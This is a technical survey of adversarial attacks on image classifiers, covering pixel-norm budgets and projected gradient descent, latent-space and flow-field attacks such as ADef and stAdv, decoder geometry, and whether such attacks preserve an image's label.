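# Adversarial attacks bounded in a latent space: the elastic attack and related methods

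## Adversarial images, pixel norms and projected gradient descent

An adversarial attack on an image classifier alters an image so that the classifier gives it the wrong label while a person still sees the same thing. Most research limits how far the attacker may change the value of any pixel. A smaller family of methods limits other quantities instead. Many of these methods adjust latent variables, which are numbers that a function turns into an image, such as small displacements that warp the picture or the internal code of a neural network that generates pictures. Others measure the change in the features that a trained network computes from the image. In all of them, the pixels may change a great deal. The elastic attack, which bends a picture as if it were printed on rubber, belongs to this family.

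An image classifier takes an array of numbers as input. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Photographs from ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, usually enter the classifier at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

An adversarial example is an input made so that a model misclassifies it, although the label a person would give it has not changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the broad form of this as f(x*) ≠ O(x*), where f is the classifier and O is an "oracle" that returns the label a person would give. If the alteration really turns a cat into a dog, the oracle also returns "dog", so a classifier that answers "dog" has made no mistake.

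An attack program cannot consult a person at every step, so researchers replace the oracle with a rule that determines which altered versions of an image x the attacker may use. These versions form the perturbation set of x. The attack searches this set for an image on which the model's loss is high. The loss increases as the model gives less probability to the correct label.

### Pixel budgets

The usual perturbation set is an l_p ball, meaning all images whose pixel values are within a fixed l_p distance ε of the original's. The radius ε is the attacker's budget. If d is the list of changes to the pixel values, its l_infinity norm is the largest entry, ignoring sign, and its l_2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

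Budgets are usually written as fractions of 255 because digital images commonly store each colour value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255. An l_infinity budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by at most 8 levels. A value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, and all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move at once. An l_2 budget is shared across all the values. With ε = 0.5 and values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the attacker could move a single value by about 127 levels or all 3,072 by a little over 2 levels each. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses both of these budgets for CIFAR-10 and an l_infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet.

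In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used linear models to explain why changes this small can matter. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size m. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by εmn. The increase grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the sum increases by about 96 times the average weight size. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

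The fast gradient sign method takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, and then moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces that single step with many smaller ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard attack. PGD increases the loss, but it is called descent because it descends the negative of the loss. For an l_infinity ball around an image x with correct label y, the algorithm runs as follows.

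1. Pick a random starting change d, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the model's loss on x + d, and the gradient g of that loss with respect to d.
3. Add α · sign(g) to d, where α is a step size smaller than ε.
4. Project: cut any entry of d that has left the range from −ε to ε back to the nearest end of it. Implementations also keep x + d within the legal pixel range.
5. Return to step 2 until the allotted number of steps has run out, then output x + d.

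In an invented example, an image has three values, (100, 150, 252), the budget is 8 levels and the step size is 2. The random start is d = (3, −7, 2), so the model's input is (103, 143, 254). The gradient there is (0.04, −0.11, 0.002). Its signs are plus, minus, plus, so the step changes d to (5, −9, 4). The middle entry exceeds the budget, so projection returns it to −8. The third pixel value would be 256, which is above the 8-bit maximum, so it is clipped to 255. The image after one step is (105, 142, 255). If the gradient is constant over the step, the loss rises by about 0.19.

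The third value got the same step of 2 as the others, although its gradient was tiny, because the sign function ignores the gradient's size. That suits an l_infinity ball, where changing one value doesn't limit how far another can change. For an l_2 ball, PGD normally steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks all the changes by the same factor. An l_2 limit of 8 levels would turn (5, −9, 4), which has length 11, into roughly (3.6, −6.5, 2.9).

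This search may miss the worst image in the ball, since the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much that matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had very similar loss values, so the researchers inferred that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. The experiment is evidence about typical behaviour and doesn't rule out a rare, much higher peak.

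### What the pixel budget stands for

The budget of 8 brightness levels is a proxy for the claim that the label has not changed. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) explain in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that a rigorous definition of "visually similar" would have to capture human perception, which is extremely difficult, so the field settled on closeness in some l_p norm. Two images that are close enough in such a norm do look alike, but the convention also falsely assumes that images that look alike must be close in the norm.

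Hardly anyone would notice if a photograph were shifted one pixel to the left. Yet wherever a black edge meets a white background, the shift changes some pixel values by 255 levels, about 32 times the usual budget. The l_infinity ball therefore excludes this shift, and a test confined to the ball doesn't measure its effect. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width. The worst combination for each image reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 model from 93% to 3%. Large modern models handle such changes better but still make errors. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested one-pixel shifts on DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two models with very large training sets. The worst such shift changed the predicted label for about 7% and 15% of ImageNet test images respectively. It affected the models' internal representation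 far more often, changing which other image was the nearest match for around 40% of images.

An l_infinity ball can also include images whose true label differs from the original's. Mądry and colleagues point out that a budget above half the pixel range lets an attacker turn any image into uniform grey, but labels can change at much smaller budgets too. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish sensitivity examples, where the model's answer changes but the true label does not, from invariance examples, where the true label changes but the model's answer does not. They built invariance examples on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, inside a ball of radius 0.4. One model was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate anywhere in that ball, yet it agreed with human labellers on only 63% of the images from their automated attack and 12% of the images that one of the authors had edited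 by hand. The proof was still correct because it concerned the original labels, which were no longer true for many of these images.

A radius of 0.4 is 102 levels, while 8/255 is only 8. Images attacked within the smaller radius usually still fit their label, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates from a small human study that about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images no longer do after a strong attack on the paper's most robust model.

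No choice of radius fixes both problems. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of l_2 size 19, and then added random noise of the same size to the original, which left the bird as visible as before. Any l_2 ball around the original that includes the noisy goldfinch also includes the pineapple. They also prove that a distance that always ranked same-label images as closer than different-label ones would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Attacks bounded in another space therefore cannot fully avoid the difficulty, but their bounds may fit human judgement better for some particular kind of change.

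### Latent variables

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, give a general form that covers most of these attacks:

x_adv = A(x, d), with the norm of d at most ε.

Here x is the original image, d is now a list of latent variables, and A is a differentiable function that produces the altered image. Ordinary pixel PGD is the special case A(x, d) = x + d. For other choices of A, the loop is almost the same. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, uses the chain rule through A to get the gradient with respect to d, takes a step, and projects d onto its own ball. The norm of d doesn't directly limit how much the pixel values change. That depends on A, and a small d can change them a lot.

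The function that turns latent variables into an image is the decoder, and it can come from two places.

A designed latent space is one whose decoder a person wrote by hand. A simple example is the attack of Engstrom and colleagues, which has three latent variables, a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and an angle. Its decoder is the standard formula for rotating and moving an image. The elastic attack also uses a designed latent space. Its latent variables form a flow field, which gives each pixel a displacement vector specifying where in the original image to read that pixel's new value. For a 224 by 224 image, the flow field contains 100,352 numbers, none of which come from training data.

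In a learned latent space, training on data has fixed the link between latent variables and images. Three kinds of model supply most of these spaces:

- An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, the decoder rebuilds the image from the code, and training rewards the pair for accurate copies.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that turns random numbers into an image and a discriminator that tries to tell its output from real photographs. Training sets the two against each other until the generator's images look real. ("Adversarial" here refers to that contest and has nothing to do with adversarial examples.)
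- A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, works inside the code space of an autoencoder. It learns to remove noise from codes, so that it can start from pure noise, clean it up over many steps and hand the result to the decoder.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, describe a general scheme for attacks in latent space, A(x, d) = D(E(x) + d), where E is an encoder and D is a decoder. When d = 0, an autoencoder returns its own reconstruction, which already differs somewhat from the original image, whereas a flow field of zeros returns the original exactly. Some GAN attacks start from a random code and have no original image, so the label to preserve is the one the attacker intended. Kaufmann and colleagues avoided generative models, objecting that attacks built on them are often hard to bound and prone to instability. But a learned space can express changes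 that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as a different hairstyle or pose.

Gradient search can also work less well in a latent space than on pixels. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss was so bumpy as a function of shift and angle that PGD often missed the worst case, and that trying all 775 combinations on a grid was a much stronger attack. A grid search is infeasible for a flow field with 100,352 entries.

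### Settings and measures

PGD as written above is a white-box attack because the attacker needs the model's parameters to compute its gradients. In a black-box setting, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or not even those. The attacker can then try a transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on a surrogate model and applies them to the unseen target. The choice of surrogate strongly affects the result. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy under a white-box attack of seven PGD steps at 8/255. When the same attack was computed on a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%. When it was computed on a copy trained only on ordinary images, accuracy was 86.0%, close to the 87.3% with no attack.

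An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, so it lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Targeted attacks are harder, so the success rates of the two kinds cannot be compared directly.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the target class. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs the model still gets right under attack. It is usually computed over all test images, including those the model got wrong before the attack, as in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026). The two figures need not add up to 100%. For example, 20 PGD steps reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from 87.3% to 45.8%. The success rate is about 48% if the attacker tries only the images the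 model originally got right, but 54% if every wrong answer over the whole test set counts. Papers differ in which images they include, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the denominator.

Both measures also depend on the attack. A weak search makes a model look robust, so researchers now commonly report AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, alongside PGD. In Bunzel's survey of RobustBench models published up to 2024, the best CIFAR-10 model reached 75.28% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255.

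That network's resistance came from adversarial training, which means training a model to classify attacked inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as a nested problem in which an inner search finds the change within the perturbation set that raises the loss most, and an outer search adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the changed input. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a typical ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 with ordinary models of the same or similar architecture and found that their accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on average. The protection also depends on the perturbation set used in training. Engstrom and colleagues found that robustness to pixel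 changes did not bring robustness to rotations and shifts.

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's hidden activations during training and never produces an altered input, so despite its name it is a different technique from attacks bounded in a latent space. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) applies it to language models.

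## Why a small latent change can be a large pixel change

Two calculations show how the same change can be tiny in latent units and very large in pixel units, or the reverse. The first is for a flow field and the second is for decoders in general.

### Shifting an edge

For example, a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), might have a black left half and a white right half. If the picture shifts left by d pixels, where d is at most 1, each pixel in the last black column takes its value from a point a fraction d of the way towards its white neighbour. Bilinear interpolation, the usual way to compute a value between pixels, mixes the two in proportion, which gives (1 − d) · 0 + d · 1 = d. All 32 pixels in that column therefore change by d. Every other pixel takes its value from surroundings of its own colour and doesn't change.

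An l_infinity budget of 8/255 allows the greyscale edge to shift by only about 0.03 of a pixel. A one-pixel shift has l_infinity size 1 and l_2 size √32, or about 5.7. In a colour image, three values change at each pixel, so the l_2 size is 9.8, about 20 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. A larger shift changes more columns, so the l_2 size grows, reaching 8 for a two-pixel shift of the greyscale edge, while the l_infinity size stays at 1.

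*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) measured both the latent change and the pixel change on real images. The attack searches for a small flow field that changes the classifier's prediction, and the size of the field is the length of its longest displacement vector. Against Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the attack succeeded on 99% of the images that the model had classified correctly. The longest displacement averaged 0.60 pixels, and the largest change in a pixel value averaged 0.20, or 52 levels out of 255. On two networks for MNIST digits, displacements of 1.1 to 1.2 pixels changed some pixel by about 0.75 on average. The photographs changed less per pixel of displacement, presumably because their edges are spread over several pixels, while a pen stroke goes from black to white in one or two.

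By the chain rule, the effect of a displacement on the model's output is the pixel gradient multiplied by the slope of the image at that point, or how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Where the image is flat, the slope is zero and the displacement has no effect, so the flow fields that Alaifari and colleagues found are concentrated on edges. For the same reason, two different flow fields can produce exactly the same image, so the size of a flow field isn't a true distance between images.

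### A ball becomes an ellipsoid

For a general decoder D, let z be the latent variables that produce the current image. The Jacobian J is a table of slopes with one row for each pixel value and one column for each latent variable. Each entry gives the rate at which that pixel value changes as that latent variable increases. For a small latent change d,

D(z + d) − D(z) ≈ Jd.

Any such J maps some set of perpendicular latent directions to perpendicular image changes, scaling each by a factor called a singular value. J therefore maps a latent l_2 ball of radius η to an ellipsoid in pixel space whose half-axes have lengths η times the singular values.

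Suppose there are two latent variables, the singular values are 10 and 0.1, and the radius is 0.5. The half-axes are then 5 and 0.05. If the longer one is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by about 23 levels. The shorter one, spread the same way, changes each value by about a quarter of a level, which rounding removes when the image is saved in 8 bits. The edge is a special case of the same rule. For a greyscale flow field, the stretch factor at each pixel is the slope of the image there, which is 1 at the sharp edge and 0 in the flat regions.

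This ellipsoid extends ten times as far as a pixel l_2 ball of radius 0.5 along its long axis but only a tenth as far along its short axis, so neither set contains the other. The ball also includes changes in the 3,070 directions perpendicular to both axes, and to first order, changing these two latent variables cannot produce any of them.

Experiments by Alaifari and colleagues fit this geometry. After they trained an MNIST network on PGD examples, PGD succeeded on 5.8% of images and their deformation attack on 20.4%. When they trained the same architecture on deformed images, PGD succeeded on every image. With a second architecture, the two attacks had similar success rates after PGD training (5.8% for PGD and 6.7% for deformations), but training on deformed images again gave no resistance to PGD.

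Real decoders can stretch their latent space much more unevenly than the example does. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, found that the squared singular values of several GANs span 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, so the singular values themselves differ by factors of roughly 300 to 100,000. These figures don't carry over exactly to pixel distance, because Wang and Ponce measured image change with LPIPS, a distance between the features that a trained network computes from two images. In their perceptual study, more than half of the participants saw no change when the code moved in the least sensitive directions. This unevenness is hard to detect by sampling random directions in the latent space, because the squared stretch along a random direction is a weighted average over all the axes, which makes most random directions look about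 equally sensitive.

*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) describes a training penalty that pushes the generator to stretch all latent directions equally, so that lengths in the latent space match lengths in the image. If the stretching were perfectly equal, the ellipsoid would be round, but it would still have only as many dimensions as there are latent variables.

### The same algorithm on a different variable

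Latent attacks often use PGD, so the useful comparison is between PGD on pixels and PGD on latent variables. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) ran both with the same loss and optimiser in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They kept each pixel value within 0.3 of the original in the pixel attack, and each of the ten numbers in the image's latent code within 0.3 of its starting value in the latent attack. The two limits are not directly comparable, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the code's entries from −2 to 2.

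| Stage | PGD on pixels | PGD on latent variables |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The original image, usually with a random change inside the pixel ball | The original's code, often with a random change inside the latent ball |
| Forward pass | Classifier | Decoder, then classifier |
| Gradient | g, with one number per pixel value | Jᵀg, with one number per latent variable |
| Step | Changes pixel values directly | Changes the latent variables, and the image changes by about J times the step |
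| Projection | Onto the pixel ball and the legal pixel range | Onto the latent ball; the decoder usually keeps pixels legal |
| Output if the change is zero | The original image | The original for a flow field, a reconstruction for an autoencoder |

The chain rule gives Jᵀg, and each entry of this vector is the rate at which the loss changes as one latent variable increases. Backpropagation through the decoder computes Jᵀg directly, without building J, which would have about 800 million entries for a 256 by 256 colour image and a code of 4,096 numbers.

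*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that a gradient step of size α in the latent space changes the image by about αJJᵀg, where g is the pixel gradient. The product JJᵀ multiplies each component of g by the square of a singular value of J. With singular values of 10 and 0.1, the factors are 100 and 0.01, so plain gradient steps barely change the image in the second direction. This may partly explain why Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, got better results from Adam, which rescales the step for each variable, than from ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

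The decoder adds computation. The attack of Shaar and colleagues takes 150 steps per image. Each step runs the Stable Diffusion decoder once, runs the classifier on four randomly resized and cropped copies of the decoded image, and backpropagates through both. A flow field takes much less computation because interpolation needs only a few multiplications per pixel.

Projection is simple when the limit applies to the latent variables. It's harder when the attacker searches over codes but wants to respect a pixel budget, as Shaar and colleagues do with a limit of 16/255. Clipping the decoded image and encoding it again would disturb the code, and no simple limit on the code corresponds to a limit on pixel values. They therefore add a penalty that grows as pixels exceed the budget, which discourages violations without ruling them out. Other attacks combine searching and bounding differently:

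- *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) describes a search over the codes of a GAN with a limit on the l_2 distance between the decoded image and the original.
- Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019), in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, keep both the code and the image close to their starting points.
- Zheng (2023), in *Latent Magic*, maximises the loss over the code with no stated radius at all.

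One of Zheng's images has an l_infinity change of 0.82, or 209 levels out of 255, and is almost indistinguishable from the original. Zheng compares it with a PGD image that has the same l_infinity limit and obvious noise. This comparison favors the latent attack because it may reach its largest change at only a few pixels along an edge, while PGD usually pushes most pixels to the limit.

Reconstruction error complicates any such measurement because an autoencoder alters the image before the attack begins. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, tested five classifiers on reconstructed images. On bedrooms and churches, accuracy was 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points lower than on the originals, with a validation set of only 600 images. On faces, four of the five classifiers did slightly better on the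 reconstructions. Using accuracy on the originals as the baseline would therefore overstate an attack's effect on the bedroom and church task, and understate it for those four classifiers on the face task. Zheng instead uses accuracy on the reconstructions as the baseline.

Another remedy is to add only the difference between two decoded images to the original. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack outputs x + D(z') − D(z), where z is the code of the original x and z' is the altered code, so it returns x exactly when z' = z. They also argue that the method expands the search from k dimensions, the length of the code, to as many as 2k. But their proof concerns the differences between all possible pairs of codes. For any one image, z is fixed, so the attack still searches a k-dimensional surface,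 shifted to pass through x.

### How much the loss can rise

A small change c to the pixels raises the loss by about g · c, which is the sum of each pixel's gradient times its change. The best pixel change of size ε follows g itself in an l_2 ball and the signs of g in an l_infinity ball. For a latent attack c = Jd, so the rise is g · Jd, which equals (Jᵀg) · d, and the best d points along Jᵀg. The largest first-order gains are:

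- pixel l_2 ball: ε‖g‖₂
- pixel l_infinity ball: ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradients
- latent l_2 ball: η‖Jᵀg‖₂

The last of these equals η√(σ₁²a₁² + σ₂²a₂² + …), where σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values and a₁, a₂, … are the components of g along the axes of the ellipsoid.

Suppose g has length 1, both radii are 0.5, and the singular values are again 10 and 0.1. The pixel l_2 attack gains 0.5. If the component of g along the long axis is 0.2, the latent attack gains about 1. If the component is only 0.05, the latent attack gains about 0.25, half as much as the pixel attack, although it moves the image about ten times as far. The two attacks gain the same amount when the component is about 0.1. These are linear estimates, and they may be inaccurate for a change as large as length 5.

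If both attacks may change the image by the same l_2 distance r, the pixel attack gains r‖g‖₂. The latent attack can move only within the tangent space, which is spanned by the ellipsoid's axes, so it gains at most r times the length of g's projection onto that space. To first order, then, a latent attack can beat a pixel attack only if its bound lets it move the image a greater l_2 distance.

Peng and colleagues measured how much of the gradient lies in the tangent space. They study model inversion, which reconstructs typical training images from a classifier, but the gradient calculation is the same. Using Stable Diffusion's autoencoder to define the tangent space, they found shares of about 0.15 and 0.18 for two ordinary face-recognition networks. A latent attack on such a network would have to move the image roughly six times as far as a pixel attack for the same first-order gain. A random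 vector would have a share of about √(k/n), where k is the number of values in the latent code and n is the number of pixel values. For Stable Diffusion, n is 48 times k, which gives 0.14, so these gradients were only slightly better aligned with realistic changes than random noise is.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) offer an explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. Natural images lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than pixel space, and the classifier is trained only near this surface. The easiest way to separate the classes is often to make the output change steeply perpendicular to the surface, with the decision boundary close to it. A tiny perpendicular step then crosses the boundary. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a version of this for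 two-layer networks whose training data lie in a flat subspace. Stutz and colleagues observed the effect directly on synthetic letters, for which they knew the true surface. For almost every pixel attack, the nearest point on the surface was the original image, so the attack had left the surface at nearly a right angle. They found it much harder to obtain successful attacks that stayed on the surface.

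The disadvantage should be smaller against robust models. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proves that, for very small random noise, a model's gradient lies along the image surface to exactly the degree that the model is robust to noise pointing off it. This fits results from Buzhinsky and colleagues, who compared an ordinary face classifier with one trained on noisy images. The smallest successful pixel attack they found was on average 3.5 times larger for the noise-trained model, but the smallest successful latent attack was about the same size for both (0.096 and 0.097 in their units).

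A flow field that displaces an image by half a pixel changes each value by half the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Where neighbours differ by more than 16 levels, the change exceeds the 8 levels that the usual pixel budget allows. In a patch of sky where they differ by 2 levels, the displacement changes each value by only 1, and a pixel attack can change it eight times as much. A flow attack cannot change a blank image, because all the pixels have the same value.

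Latent attacks are even weaker if the attacker must also stay within a tight limit on pixel changes. Khine and colleagues point out that the images a decoder can produce often include none of the adversarial images within a small pixel ball around the original, partly because of reconstruction error.

### Why the label should survive

An attack preserves semantics if a person would still give the altered image the same label. The usual argument that latent-space attacks do this has three premises: the decoder produces only plausible images, nearby codes produce images with the same label, and the search stays close to the starting code. If all three hold, the altered image is a plausible member of the original class, and the classifier is wrong if it assigns a different label.

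Buzhinsky and colleagues support the first premise by noting that a random code from the distribution used in training usually decodes to a plausible image. But an attack searches for its code, and it can find one that the decoder handles badly and that fools the classifier for that reason. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) contains a simple counterexample, in which moving a code in a straight line along a "zoom" direction eventually distorts the picture. In face experiments by Buzhinsky and colleagues, about half of the smallest successful changes at one setting produced visible artefacts. The altered codes were more probable under the training distribution than the original ones, so a probable code doesn't guarantee a clean image. Image quality improved when they shrank the codes by 29% instead of 11% before the search, which moved the codes closer to the average face.

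A designed decoder can fail in the same way. If every pixel moves in a different direction, the flow field scrambles the picture even when each displacement is short. Spatial attacks therefore need some control on smoothness, such as total variation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) measures flow fields by their total variation, which is zero for a uniform shift.

Dia and colleagues rely on the second premise when they keep the altered code close to the original, but it can't hold everywhere if one decoder covers several classes. For example, a latent variable t might control how far the lower loop of a handwritten digit is closed. At t = 0 everyone reads a 5, at t = 1 everyone reads a 6, and people switch at t = 0.5. With a radius of 0.2, an attack that starts from t = 0.1 can reach only fives, but one that starts from t = 0.4 can reach 0.6, where the digit is a 6. A classifier that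 then answers "6" is right, but its answer counts as a successful attack. A smaller radius leaves fewer starting points with this problem, but some near the boundary will always have it.

Stutz and colleagues use the same pair of digits to illustrate the danger. They count an altered image as adversarial only if its original label is still the most probable under the true data distribution. Nobody can compute that distribution for real images, so they train a separate encoder and decoder for each class and assume that the decoder for fives produces only fives. The label is therefore only as reliable as the decoder, and they acknowledge that their learned decoders sometimes produce images off the true surface.

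With a shared decoder, the problem can be worse than the digit example suggests, because the most sensitive latent directions may be the ones that change the label. Wang and Ponce found that some of these directions change the object's class, and that in GANs trained on faces, some change apparent sex and age. Stutz and colleagues and Buzhinsky and colleagues both tested classifiers that label faces as male or female. With a shared decoder, an attack on such a classifier could succeed by changing the face's apparent sex. Both groups avoided this by giving each class its own decoder.

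The third premise fails most plainly when the search has no radius, as in Zheng's attack. A search for the smallest successful change can also end up far away if the classifier is hard to fool. On MNIST, Buzhinsky and colleagues found that this search had to make very large changes to the codes, which took them into parts of the latent space where the generator had never been trained. The effect of a fixed radius also depends on the size of the image. Alaifari and colleagues accept displacements of up to 3 pixels on ImageNet, which is 1% of the width of a 299-pixel photograph. On a 28-pixel digit, the same distance is 11% of the width, which may be enough to close the gap that separates a 5 from a 6.

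## Spatially transformed adversarial examples (Xiao et al., 2018)

The best-known attack that optimises a flow field is stAdv, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. They started from the distinction in computer graphics between lighting and material, which determine how bright each point of an object is, and geometry, which determines where each point lands in the picture. Earlier attacks mostly changed the brightness, whereas stAdv changes only the geometry. Its latent space is a designed one, with two numbers per pixel.

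### From flow field to image

Each pixel of the adversarial image, at column u and row v, has a flow vector (Δu, Δv) and takes its value from the original image at column u + Δu and row v + Δv. This is backward warping, because the vector points from the new pixel back to its source. It gives every output pixel exactly one value, whereas forward warping would move each original pixel to a new place, leaving gaps where no pixel lands and collisions where several do. With backward warping, the picture moves in the opposite direction to the vectors, so if every vector points one pixel to the right, the picture shifts one pixel to the left.

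The source location (u', v') usually falls between pixels, so stAdv uses bilinear interpolation over the four pixels q that surround it:

x_adv = Σ x(q) · (1 − |u' − u_q|) · (1 − |v' − v_q|)

For example, a pixel at column 10, row 5 with the flow vector (0.25, 0) takes its new value from a point a quarter of the way between column 10, where the original value is 0.2, and column 11, where it is 0.8. Those two pixels get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the two pixels in the next row get zero, so the new value is 0.75 · 0.2 + 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.35. If the vector is instead (0.25, 0.5) and the next row holds 0.4 and 0.6, the same weights give 0.45 for that row, and the new value is the average of the two rows' results, 0.40.

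The formula also gives the gradient. In the first example, as Δu grows, the value rises by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per pixel of displacement, until the source passes column 11 and a different pair of neighbours determines the slope. The gradient therefore depends only on the pixels immediately around the source.

The four weights are never negative and sum to 1, so the new value lies between the lowest and highest of the four source pixels. An stAdv image therefore can't contain a bright speck unless the original has something bright nearby. This explains Xiao and colleagues' observation that stAdv images seldom show the grainy noise that pixel attacks add.

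### The objective

PGD searches inside a fixed perturbation set. stAdv has no such set and instead minimises a sum of two terms over all flow fields f:

L_adv(x, f) + τ · L_flow(f)

The first term comes from the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), an earlier method that looks for the smallest pixel change that produces a chosen wrong label. For a target class t it is

L_adv = max( max over i ≠ t of g_i − g_t, κ )

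where g_i is the logit of class i, the raw score that the network later converts into a probability. The constant κ controls how confidently the network must choose the target, and the experiments use κ = 0. Suppose the target is "dog" and the highest logits are 6.0 for "cat" and 3.5 for "dog". The loss is then 2.5, and it reaches zero as soon as "dog" draws level. After that, the only way to reduce the sum is to make the deformation gentler, so the finished image tends to lie very close to the decision boundary.

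The second term is the total variation of the flow field:

L_flow = Σ over p, Σ over q next to p, of √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² )

The flow loss adds up the differences between the flow vectors of adjacent pixels but does not penalize the length of the vectors themselves. A uniform shift therefore has zero flow loss, even if it moves the image by ten pixels.

The objective penalizes deformation with weight τ but sets no hard limit on displacement, so an image that is difficult to attack ends up with a larger deformation. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, object that such a penalty has no direct connection to a measurable attack strength, which makes it hard to compare models at equal strength. Their attack, like the later Elastic attack, puts a hard limit on displacement.

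Total variation also gives a tear and a gradual stretch the same penalty. If the vectors along a row go from 0 to 1 pixel, the differences add up to 1 whether the change happens in a single jump or in ten steps of 0.1. A penalty on squared differences would be 1 for the jump and only 0.1 for the gradual stretch, so it would favour smooth bending much more strongly.

Xiao and colleagues state that τ was 0.05 in all their experiments, although an appendix describes a search over values from 0.0005 to 0.05 for the least deformation that still fooled the network. They minimise the objective with L-BFGS, which chooses each step's direction using recent gradients and an estimate of the objective's curvature derived from them. A backtracking line search then tries a step in that direction and shortens it until the objective falls far enough. The method needs no projection because the deformation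 is not constrained to a set. Zhang and Wang considered that this solver required too much computation for adversarial training, which has to compute new attacks for every batch of images.

### Results on ordinary networks

The first experiments were targeted white-box attacks on undefended networks. The attacks succeeded 99.95%, 99.98% and 100% of the time on three MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, they succeeded 99.56% of the time on a ResNet-32 with 0.47 million parameters and 98.84% of the time on a wide ResNet-34 with 46 million, so a hundredfold increase in size gave almost no protection.

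A success rate near 100% is not very surprising when displacement has no limit. The amount of deformation the attack needed matters more, but it is hard to interpret because the appendix gives root-mean-square displacements without a unit: 0.052 for MNIST, 0.0028 for CIFAR-10 and 0.00021 for ImageNet-style photographs. The unit is probably not pixels. If it were, no pixel's source in a 299 by 299 photograph could have moved more than 0.063 pixels, even if all the movement were at one point. The longest vector in ADef, the flow attack of Alaifari and colleagues, averaged 0.60 pixels on the same architecture, even though ADef only had to produce a wrong label, not a particular one. If the unit is the width of the image, the typical displacements are about 1.5 pixels for a digit, 0.09 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.06 for a photograph, which seems more plausible.

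The flow fields are strongest along the edges of objects. When the attack makes the network classify a handwritten 0 as a "2", the vectors cluster on the pen stroke, sometimes pointing in different directions along it. When it makes the network classify a photograph of a mountain bike as a "goldfish", a "Maltese dog" or a "tabby cat", nearly 90% of the flow falls on the bike in each case, although the photograph contains other objects. Xiao and colleagues take this as confirmation that networks rely on edges. They may be right, but the pattern is weak evidence, because any flow attack concentrates on edges, whatever the network has learned.

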